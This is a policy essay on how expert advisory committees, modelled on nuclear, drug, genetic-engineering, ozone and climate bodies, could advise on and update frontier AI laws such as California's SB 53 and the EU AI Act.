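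Anthropic has promised to rewrite the clauses that override state laws, and Cimino said the risk thresholds probably needed reviewing. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

### Legal objections in the United States

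A licensing law for AI would probably face a court challenge. Mark and Scher, one of whom works at MIRI, conclude that a carefully written law could survive it.

The constitutional objection is that requiring a licence to release software amounts to requiring a licence to speak. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence to publish an encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech. The case never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, because people read and discuss them, but not its weights, which only instruct a machine. The First Amendment probably also protects the text that people produce with a model.

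Even if a court treated a model as speech, some licensing would be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short deadline, quick review by a judge, and a rule that the censor must go to court and justify the ban. Anthropic's draft would meet the last requirement easily. Secrecy orders on AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

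Another objection is that agencies can't create such a regime from old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress could answer this objection by passing a statute. That would also settle doubts like those the order against Fable 5 raised about how far export law lets the government control the mere use of a model.

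Developers could also object to losing a licence without a fair hearing. Mark and Scher consider this a small risk, provided the law specifies what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Under American administrative law, an agency must generally give notice and a chance to correct a violation before it withdraws a licence, unless public safety requires faster action.

Mark and Scher worry more about speed. An agency usually has to publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them, which can take longer than the useful life of a model. A committee could add to the delay, but it could also make a regulator's decisions easier to defend, because a judge would see the evidence, the reasoning and the dissents in one public document. The conditions must still follow from criteria that developers could read beforehand, because a licence that depended only on the experts'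 opinions at the time would invite a justified legal challenge.

### The reactor committee

Congress gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards its legal powers after the Atomic Energy Commission suppressed one of the committee's letters. In June 1956 the committee told the commission that it lacked the information to be sure the Fermi reactor would be safe at its planned site near Detroit. The commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, kept the letter from the public and issued a construction permit two months later. In response, Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act in 1957, required it to review every application to build or operate a power reactor, and made its reports public except where they contained secrets.

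The law still has this form. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulatory work, appoints up to 15 members to the committee for four-year terms. A subcommittee studies the application and the NRC staff's safety evaluation, and the full committee then questions both the staff and the applicant, mostly in public. The committee reports in a letter, which becomes part of the official record, and members who disagree can add their own comments. The NRC doesn't have to follow the committee's advice. The committee reviews changes to an existing licence only if the NRC refers them.

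Reviewing single cases has sometimes exposed a general problem. In 1966, while considering two unusually large reactors, committee members became worried that a melted core could break through the containment building. They considered writing a general letter about it, but the commission persuaded them to accept a task force instead. Regulators also began to demand better emergency cooling. A committee that wrote only general criteria might have noticed the danger much later.

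The Fermi reactor partly melted down in October 1966, without harming anyone outside the plant. A metal plate that the designers had added late, as a safety measure, had come loose and blocked the coolant. The accident is a reason to heed advice, but also to be careful when attaching conditions, since a measure added for safety can cause an accident.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The order also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the committee still had to report on new reactors, including TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming, for which the NRC granted a construction permit in March 2026.

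The statute thus protected the committee's existence and its central task, but not its capacity. It sets a maximum number of members but no minimum, and lets the NRC decide which licence changes the committee sees. The order's narrower focus had some merit, since routine matters take experts' time away from new designs. But the committee should decide what counts as novel, because a regulator that makes this decision can keep the most awkward questions off the agenda.

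### Votes on medicines

The FDA's advisory committees give a clearer answer than a letter would, because members vote on a set question, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They vote electronically at the same time, so nobody can wait to see how a colleague votes, and then each member explains their vote. The FDA makes the final decision.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committee recommendations on drugs, vaccines and medical devices from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA did next. The agency disagreed with 22% of the recommendations, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers.

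Daval and colleagues (2023) looked only at drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and separated favourable votes from unfavourable ones:

| Committee's vote | How often the FDA's action matched it |
|---|---|
| All votes on approvals, withdrawals and safety measures | 88% |
| In favour of a new drug | 97% |
| Against a new drug | 67% |

In this study the agency was more often lenient, approving a third of the new drugs its advisers had voted against. The studies covered different products and years, and may also differ in how they classified a drug that its advisers had supported but the FDA turned down at first and approved two years later. Such a drug counts as a disagreement if a study uses the FDA's first decision, but as an agreement if it uses the last.

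Neither study shows how much the votes influenced the agency. The FDA and its advisers look at the same trial data, so they would often agree even if the FDA never read the votes. The agency also writes the questions and largely decides which drugs a committee sees. Unfavourable votes are therefore the better test of influence, and the results suggest that the FDA treats them as a serious warning it may overrule.

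The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went against its advisory committee when it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 ten committee members voted that the company's one successful trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and none voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds, its effect on a protein in the brain. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues. The disagreement was public, and doctors and insurers took notice of it. The company gave up the drug in 2024.

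The FDA has been asking for such votes less often, and by the start of 2026 a public vote on a new drug had become an exception. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. KFF Health News counted seven committee meetings between President Trump's return to office and September 2025, compared with 22 in the same months of 2024. In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs, partly because they took so much work.

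A 2007 law requires the FDA, before it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, either to consult a committee or to explain in its decision letter why it didn't. This duty has proved weak because a brief explanation satisfies it. An AGI law could impose the same duty but list the acceptable reasons for not consulting the committee, for example that it has already reviewed a model of the same class with the same safeguards.

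### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Genetic engineering is the closest parallel to the uncertainty about AI. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because nobody knew whether the resulting organisms could spread disease. That October, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

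The NIH's first guidelines on recombinant DNA research, published in 1976, sorted experiments by presumed danger and prescribed four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. Some experiments required the committee's review and the NIH director's approval. Biosafety committees at universities oversaw much of the other work. The rules bound only institutions that took NIH money, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

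Scientists then tested the fears by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. These proved far less infectious than the virus. Other work showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* rarely survived in the human gut. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules in steps, moving classes of experiment to lower containment or exempting them.

The committee then turned to gene therapy and reviewed proposed trials in public, including the first approved one, which treated a four-year-old girl with an immune disorder in 1990. By the mid-1990s, many proposed trials resembled earlier ones, and the FDA was reviewing them too. In 1997 the NIH ended the committee's power to approve or reject trials but kept public discussion of unusual cases.

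In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH then asked researchers about trials that used the same type of virus and learned of 691 serious adverse events. The rules required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Without the missing reports, the committee had little chance of noticing a pattern in the events, though many were unrelated to the treatment.

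An Institute of Medicine panel later recommended that the committee review individual trials only in exceptional cases, and the NIH adopted that approach. By 2018 the FDA had more than 700 active applications to test gene therapies, and had enough experience to judge them without a second federal review. The NIH stopped reviewing individual trials in 2019 and replaced the committee with one that advises on new biotechnologies.

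The committee gave up power because it had learned enough, which is rare. The process took 45 years, but the largest relaxations came within the first decade, when there were experiments to justify them.

### What carries over to AI

The reactor committee's best feature is its legal duty to review each new design and report in a public letter. An AGI law could require the same for the first model of each new class, such as the first that can run a laboratory or do most of an AI researcher's job. For ordinary updates, an AGI committee would need the right to start a review itself. A reactor committee needs that right less, because a reactor stays much the same for decades after approval.

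Speed is the main obstacle to copying the rest. Even a ten-week review of Claude Opus 4.5 would have ended as its successor arrived. Authorising a range of ability instead of a single version, as in the laboratory agent's update condition, would make most of these reviews unnecessary. The FDA already does something similar for medical devices that contain AI. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can describe in advance its planned updates and how it will test them, then make them without a new application. That suits a device with a narrow purpose, but a general model can gain an ability its developer didn't plan, so the tests would have to cover more than the abilities the developer meant to improve.

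An AGI committee could adopt the FDA's practice of simultaneous voting, with a separate question for each danger. A single vote on whether a model is "safe" would hide a split between members worried about hacking and members worried about loss of control. It would also help to ask whether the evidence is good enough to judge a danger before asking how large the danger is. Drug reviewers can compare thousands of patients who took a medicine with thousands who didn't, while the best test of an AI model's behaviour may be a few hundred runs that the model could recognise as a test.

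The history of recombinant DNA regulation supports starting with strict conditions and relaxing them class by class. The evidence for relaxing them stayed valid because bacteria were no more dangerous in 1980 than in 1975, but a finding that one AI model can't help a novice grow a virus may not hold for its successor. Each relaxation should therefore expire after a set period, perhaps a year, unless someone has repeated the tests. Gelsinger's death is another reason to keep incident reporting fully in force after the committee stops reviewing a class of models.

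When the hazards are poorly measured, conditions can also help measure them. A regulator could permit release to a limited number of customers, study the records, and then widen the release, much as drug companies move from small trials to large ones. If a model does something seriously wrong in one job out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 jobs has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but a trial of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Frontier models work fast enough that the larger trial might take only days.

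Staged release can't reveal a catastrophe that happens once in a hundred million jobs, and if it did, the harm would already have been done. The committee therefore has to judge the safety case for such dangers before anyone uses the model, and possibly before the developer trains it. Its members may disagree by a factor of a hundred about the probability of a catastrophe. They should publish the range of their estimates and advise the regulator which condition they would keep even if the lowest estimate were right.

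## Recommendations for changing the law

When no authorisation condition can deal with a problem, the committee has to recommend changing the law. How long the change takes depends largely on how much power the legislature has already delegated.

### What can change without a new statute

EU law draws a formal line between delegated legislation and statute, because legislators may let the European Commission amend only the "non-essential elements" of an act. An AI statute could divide the work like this:

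| Subject | A minister or agency could change | Only a new statute should change |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The computing power or measured ability at which duties begin | Whether the law reaches models that a company uses only internally |
| Testing | The list of required tests and the pass marks | Inspectors' right to enter a laboratory |
| Incidents | The kinds of incident that developers must report | Criminal penalties for hiding one |
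| Emergencies | Technical standards for shutting a model down | The power to order a shutdown |

Changes to definitions are hard to classify because they can either widen the law's coverage or change what it regulates. If a minister halves the computing threshold in the definition of a frontier model, the law covers more models of the same kind. Adding every chatbot that gives medical advice would extend the law to a different kind of system, which amounts to making a new law.

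The committee can't advise a minister whether to raise or lower a computing-power threshold until the statute makes clear whether it is meant to cover dangerous models or leading ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold meant to keep covering models with the same dangerous abilities has to fall to a tenth of its original value in about 27 months. But developers also use more computing power every year, so a threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

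### Routes from advice to law

Anything in the table's right-hand column requires legislation, so the committee can only advise the legislature on it. Legislators may ignore the advice, and even if they like it, they have to find time for a bill. Under some texts, such as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, even changing a definition requires this slow process.

A faster route is for the statute to let a minister change the rules by delegated legislation, with a duty to consult the committee first. The minister can reject the committee's advice, but a court may strike down regulations made without asking for it.

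A statute can allow the minister to issue temporary orders immediately in an emergency. Each order lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature confirms it. This suits a danger the committee has only just noticed, because a mistaken order expires without anyone having to repeal it.

Whichever route it uses, the committee should attach draft wording and estimate how many models and developers the change would affect. For example, it could propose lowering the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵ operations and state that this would add eleven models from four companies. A minister could sign a proposal that specific, and the four companies could dispute its details, whereas a general call to lower the threshold is easy to ignore.

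### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to update these three definitions.

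The first recommendations were not yet due in early December 2026. In August, the State of California's register entry for the review, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed. The California Department of Technology had invited public comments, but its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* stated that it would review only those received before 1 June.

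The department can only recommend changes to the Legislature, which would have to pass a bill. An ordinary California bill that passes in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, so evidence submitted on the last day for comments would take 19 months to affect the law. If AI's time horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow more than sixfold in that time. The Legislature can make a bill take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house.

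Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have allowed quicker changes to the law's definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that these drafts let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, and that the final bill replaced this power with the department's recommendations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill with this slower mechanism a year after vetoing SB 1047, which provided for yearly updates by regulation. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, he wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

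The review's instructions also favour a threshold based on computing power that rises over time. The department must try to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of AI development, which suggests raising the threshold as the leading developers advance, even if older models are still dangerous. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. Computing power does well on all three criteria, while measured ability does badly because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

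In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the expert report that preceded SB 53, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommended using computing power as a first filter and tests of ability to make up for its limitations. Under this approach, developers would know in advance that they might be covered, and the heaviest duties would apply only to models that turned out to be dangerous.

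The best defence of SB 53's caution is that legislators knew little when they wrote it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because acting too early could entrench rules that don't work. From January 2027, the Attorney General will send the Legislature a yearly anonymised summary of whistleblowers' reports, which will provide some of this evidence from inside the companies.

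California's larger changes have moved much faster than its definitions. On 18 September 2026, after a series of AI agents had hacked outside companies, Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consult national experts and assess at least four ideas:

- stationing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
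- having independent verifiers check the safety documents that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- adding more kinds of loss of control to the incidents that developers must report

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the report's results on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the report as outside experts. It recommended baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. It also went beyond the four ideas by proposing a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported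 that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

Legislators introduced bills on several of these subjects on 7 December, 80 days after the order. The Department of Technology will have spent at least seven months on three definitions, counting from the end of its call for comments. The temporary group had a governor's full attention during a scandal, which a standing committee can't count on. But the comparison suggests that California used one of its slowest procedures for its easiest changes.

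### The EU's adjustable threshold

The European Commission can itself change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class. *Article 51* of the Act requires it to amend the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts when technical progress makes this necessary.

The Commission can also update Annex XIII of the AI Act, which lists the criteria for putting a model below the threshold into the same class. They include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Updating these criteria could matter more than changing the threshold. If a committee discovered a small model with unusual hacking skills, it could recommend a criterion that describes those skills, which would avoid adding every other model of that size to the class.

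The Commission consults experts named by the member states before it adopts a delegated act, but the AI Act doesn't require it to consult the scientific panel. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. An objection from either stops the change. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

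The procedure is sensible, but it keeps the law current only if officials act quickly, and the Commission has been slow to use it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, and that it hadn't committed to doing so. Tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The Commission may have had a good reason to wait, since developers were preparing for enforcement in August and a late change would have disrupted their plans.

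Full legislation can be faster than one might expect. The Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, and the resulting *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026) is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. The Parliament and the Council agreed on the amendments while the Commission was still considering whether to change one number in the act.

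A deadline would help keep the threshold up to date. The amended act sets no date for the Commission's duty to update it, though it requires the Commission to adopt certain other delegated acts, on high-risk systems that existing product laws already cover, by 2 August 2027. Legislators could require the Commission to decide every six months whether to change the threshold, and to publish its reasons if it changes nothing.

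### Ozone: tighter limits without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has the best-tested system for using expert advice to update its limits. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments agreed on a general convention in March 1985. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

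The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to reassess its controls at least every four years, to keep up with changes in the science. They use reports from expert panels, which they convene at least a year in advance. One panel covers atmospheric science, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third technology and economics. The technology panel has included engineers from companies that used the chemicals, because they knew which substitutes worked.

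When the evidence justifies tighter limits on a substance the treaty already lists, the parties can make an "adjustment". A government must propose it at least six months before the meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. If 110 developing countries and 40 others vote, the proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the others, so neither group can impose limits on the other. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification, including those that voted against it. So far the parties have always agreed without a vote.

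Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In London in June 1990, after the panels' first reports in 1989, governments adjusted the treaty to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000 and amended it to cover more chemicals. The adjustment took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992, 17 months later. In November 1992, governments moved the rich countries' phase-out of CFCs forward again, to 1996.

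The gap has since widened. In 2009, governments proposed adding hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol. They agreed on the amendment in October 2016, it took effect in January 2019, and the United States didn't ratify it until 2022.

Experts also review the exceptions. From 1992, a country that still needed a banned substance could apply for an essential-use exemption if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and had no feasible alternative. Experts checked each application, and the parties decided whether to grant it. Asthma inhalers were the main case, and the exemptions shrank as companies developed inhalers without CFCs. A similar procedure covered the pesticide methyl bromide, for which the American exemption fell from about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 to about 235 tonnes for 2016, its last year.

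An AI law could copy the Montreal Protocol's exemptions almost unchanged. If the law forbade models above a certain ability, a hospital or a security agency could apply to use one for a named purpose. The committee would check whether a weaker model could do the job, and the permission would expire. The limits would be harder to copy, because a tonne of CFCs has the same effect on the ozone layer whoever makes it, while two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly.

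### Mitochondrial donation: permission by stages

British law on mitochondrial donation shows how repeated expert reviews can lead lawmakers to permit something new and risky. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe or fatal disease. Doctors can move the mother's other DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, so the child inherits a very small amount of DNA from a third person.

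Parliament prohibited fertility clinics from using altered eggs and embryos but added an exception in advance. A 2008 amendment let ministers make regulations to allow treatment for serious mitochondrial disease. In April 2010 researchers in Newcastle reported that one technique worked in human embryos in the laboratory. The next steps were:

1. In February 2011 the Health Secretary asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the fertility regulator, for an expert review. The panel reported in April. It found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but asked for specific further experiments.
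2. The panel reviewed the new results in March 2013 and again in June 2014. Meanwhile the HFEA consulted the public, and an independent bioethics council published its own report.
3. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. They took effect in October.
4. A fourth scientific review, in November 2016, supported cautious use. The HFEA agreed in December and licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017. It also approves each patient separately.
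5. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight healthy babies to seven women.

The panel returned to the same questions each time and checked whether the experiments it had requested had answered them, so politicians could see the evidence improving and opponents could see which doubts remained. Parliament decided whether the country should allow the treatment, and left decisions about individual clinics and patients to the regulator.

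This would be a good model for lifting a ban on a class of AI system. A committee could publish the experiments it wants to see, review them every year, and recommend regulations when the results justify them. The process would be too slow for stopping a dangerous system, since almost five years passed between the Newcastle experiment and the votes. The delay was very hard on the families who waited, but a mistake could have harmed children and, through daughters, later generations.

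### Drugs: consultation and temporary orders

Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, British ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they propose an order to control a new drug or move one to another class. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the order. The council must also keep drug misuse under review, and it can make recommendations without being asked. Ministers can disagree with the council, as they did over cannabis before they dismissed its chairman, David Nutt.

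Chemists were soon inventing drugs faster than this procedure could handle. In November 2011 ministers gained the power to ban a drug for up to 12 months while the council studied it. They must still seek the council's advice, but it aims to give a first opinion within 20 working days. The ban lapses after 40 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve it. It covers making, importing and supplying the drug, but not possessing it for personal use, so users don't become criminals because of a provisional judgement.

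Ministers first used the power against methoxetamine, a substitute for ketamine that Britain had reported to Europe's drug monitoring agency in November 2010. The temporary ban began on 5 April 2012. The council's full report in October recommended permanent control, which took effect on 26 February 2013, before the temporary order ran out.

By contrast, the government rejected the council's advice on nitrous oxide (laughing gas). The council had looked at the gas in 2015, and in September 2021 ministers asked for a new assessment. In its report of 6 March 2023, the council accepted that heavy use can damage nerves, but advised against control under the 1971 Act. Supplying the gas for people to get high was already illegal, and the council thought that making possession a crime would be out of proportion to the harm. It suggested other measures, such as restricting sales to the public. Three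 weeks later the government announced a ban, partly because of antisocial behaviour by users. Both Houses approved the order, and possession became an offence on 8 November 2023.

The duty to consult couldn't stop the ban, and arguably shouldn't have, since how much nuisance the public must tolerate is a political question. But it gave MPs the council's reasons before they voted. Without the duty, ministers could have presented the ban as scientifically necessary.

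### How long each change took

| Legal change | Starting point | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limits on CFCs | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | January 1989 | 14½ years |
| Full phase-out of CFCs | First panel reports, 1989 | March 1991 | Under 2 years |
| Mitochondrial donation | Newcastle experiment, April 2010 | October 2015 | 5½ years |
| Temporary ban on methoxetamine | Report to the European agency, November 2010 | April 2012 | 17 months |
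| Permanent ban on methoxetamine | The same | February 2013 | 27 months |
| Ban on nitrous oxide | Request for a new review, September 2021 | November 2023 | 26 months |

The starting points aren't fully comparable. The nitrous oxide ban took about eight years, counting from the council's first look at the drug in 2015, and the panel reports on ozone came long after the first evidence. Even so, the ozone case shows how much time a power granted in advance can save. Governments needed more than 14 years to agree on limits and bring them into force, but then less than two to turn a 50% cut into a complete phase-out. Methoxetamine is another example. British ministers had no power to make a temporary order for the first year after the drug was reported to Europe. Once they had that power, the ban came within five months.

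A five-month procedure would be barely tolerable for AI, but most of the procedures in the table took more than two years, which would be too long. An AGI committee therefore needs the power to issue temporary orders, and the statute should include it from the start because legislators are unlikely to add it in the week of an emergency.

The speed of a legal change is, on its own, a poor guide to its quality. The ban on nitrous oxide took less than half as long as the regulations on mitochondrial donation, but the government imposed it against the conclusions of the evidence review it had requested.

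### Who should be able to move a threshold

The main objection to this is democratic. A threshold determines who must obey the law, so a minister or agency that can move it can create or remove legal duties without the debate a statute would get. British lawyers call a power to amend a statute by regulation a "Henry VIII clause". MPs can usually only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, and the House of Commons last rejected any in 1979. The UK superintelligence bill would give the Home Secretary a good deal of this power.

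The experts did not change the law by themselves in any of these cases. Ministers, the parties to a treaty or both Houses of Parliament made the decision, so experts are less of a threat than the objection suggests. A more realistic worry is that a minister would use the power while ignoring the experts. The minister could also weaken the law by raising the threshold until it covered hardly anyone, which a developer's lobbyists would find easier to arrange than the repeal of an act.

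Arnold and Bernardo treat overreach as one of three obstacles to updating, along with uncertainty for companies and agencies' lack of expertise. They warned that Californian bills would probably lose their updating mechanisms unless someone championed them. SB 1047 was a poor example, because LegiPlex's summary mentions regulations that the bill's board would have had to approve. But SB 53 later lost the Attorney General's power, much as they had feared.

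To prevent overreach, they propose a purpose clause, which states in the law what an update may and may not do. It could limit updates to the most advanced models, or to those that substantially increase a named danger, so that nobody could use a law about catastrophes to regulate ordinary chatbots. They would also have the law list the evidence that the updater must consider, set dates for reviews, and require notice of changes and a chance for the public to comment. Of these measures, fixed dates help companies most, because a developer can plan for a review that happens every January.

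A purpose clause gives judges a reason to strike down an absurd extension. It helps less when a threshold is simply too high or too low, because judges will hesitate to overrule an agency on a technical number. Numerical limits would be stricter. A statute could set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and let the minister move it anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. If methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, models would need fewer operations to reach the same ability, and a minister who lowered the threshold to match would reach the lower limit in a little over two years. The legislature would then have to debate the subject again, as it should about every two years.

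A legislative veto, like the one over the EU's delegated acts, keeps elected members in control without making them vote on every change. The United States can't simply copy it, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision. Congress can still cancel a regulation by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto that, and a president will usually defend the administration's rules. American legislators would do better to make each change expire unless Congress renews it, though a necessary rule could then lapse because Congress was busy or divided.

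California's SB 27 would let the government adjust its limits on AI research over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorsed the bill but wrote that a year earlier he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now considers that risk worth taking because he expects that AI could be improving itself within a year. If he is right about the timing, waiting for a perfect procedure would be a mistake. But unless the bill makes the power expire, officials will keep it after the reason for it has gone if he turns out to be wrong.

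The law could make it easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen it. A minister warned by the committee could tighten it immediately, by an order that would lapse after six months unless the legislature confirmed it. The committee's opinion would be published with the order. To loosen the threshold, the minister would first need both the committee's opinion and a vote of the legislature. This favours caution, and developers would fairly complain that six months is a long time to keep a harmless model off the market. They could ask the committee to review the order after one month, and the minister could withdraw it without a vote if there turned out to be no danger.

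## Reports and the government's duty to reply

An advisory committee can't block a decision, so its influence depends on what it publishes and whether anyone in government has to reply. When British ministers banned nitrous oxide against the drugs council's advice, MPs could read the council's reasons before they voted.

### Four kinds of report

| Report | When it is due | First readers | Main contents |
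|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Every six or twelve months | The public and the legislature | What has changed, how well safeguards are working, recommendations, a score for each earlier recommendation |
| Event | Within about 30 days of a trigger, such as a serious incident | The public and the regulator | Whether the finding is real, and which conditions or rules should change |
| Urgent | Within hours or days | The minister and the regulator, then the public | What members know and don't know, one recommended action, the date of the next update |
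| Confidential | When publication would help an attacker or expose a secret source | Named readers | The withheld evidence, the reason for withholding it, a date for reconsidering |

Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises on cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate, offers a good model for the regular report. Section 36 of the Climate Change Act 2008, in *Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change*, requires the committee to give its views each year on the progress made towards the country's targets, the further progress needed, and whether the country is likely to meet them. The last matters most because it forces members to make a judgement. A similar law could require an AGI committee to state whether existing safeguards are likely to hold until its next report.

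The committee should also state how confident it is. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) graded the government's plans for reaching its 2030 target. Credible plans covered 44% of the necessary cuts, plans with some risks 15%, plans with significant risks 19%, and inadequate plans 4%. The government had no plans for the other 17% or so. A minister learns much more from this than from a statement that the country is off track. An AGI committee could grade each developer's safeguards against each danger in the same way, if it published the criteria for every grade. It should grade the evidence separately, since members may think a danger is unlikely while knowing that every test came from the developer.

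A report should state how many members share any dissent and what evidence would change their minds. A minister can then order a test to get that evidence instead of choosing between two groups of experts.

Checking earlier recommendations takes more work, but without it a government can make the same promise every year. The Climate Change Committee made 43 priority recommendations to the UK government in 2025. A year later it judged progress good on 8, moderate on 13, insufficient on 17 and absent on 4, and said it was too early to judge the remaining one. It explained each score. The committee accepts that ministers may choose another policy that cuts emissions as much, but it complained that they had often done too little and proposed no alternative. An AGI committee should also let ministers choose equally effective alternatives to its recommendations.

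### How strongly advice can bind

| Duty on government | Example | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Pentagon committee's single report | Send it to Congress; nobody has to answer it |
| Reply by a deadline | The Climate Change Committee's annual progress report | Respond to its points in Parliament by 15 October |
| Follow or explain | The same committee's advice on carbon budgets | Publish reasons for choosing a different level |
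| Carry out the advice | Some recommendations on vaccines in England | Implement them as far as is reasonably practicable |

If the law requires no reply, a minister can say for years that the government is considering the advice. A deadline makes that harder. The UK's Climate Change Committee must report by 30 June, and section 37 of the Climate Change Act 2008 (*Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change*) gives the government until 15 October to respond. The government's reply to the 2025 report includes a table of UK departments' answers to the recommendations, so readers can see which departments rejected which recommendations.

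Ministers have not always met the October deadline. The UK Government (2023) published its reply to the 2022 report on 30 March 2023, more than five months late. The reply to the 2025 report was two weeks late, appearing on 29 October in the UK Government's online collection *Government responses to the Committee on Climate Change (CCC) annual progress reports* (2016). The act lets ministers extend the deadline by order, so a late reply isn't necessarily unlawful. The act also sets no penalty for lateness.

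Three and a half months is also too long for AI. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by more than 80% in that time. The American Energy Secretary normally has only 45 days to accept or reject, in writing, recommendations from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the nuclear weapons watchdog. If the secretary rejects one and the board reaffirms it, the secretary must make a final decision and explain it to Congress. When the board finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation also goes to the president. An AGI law could allow 30 days for a reply to a regular report and two or three days for an urgent one.

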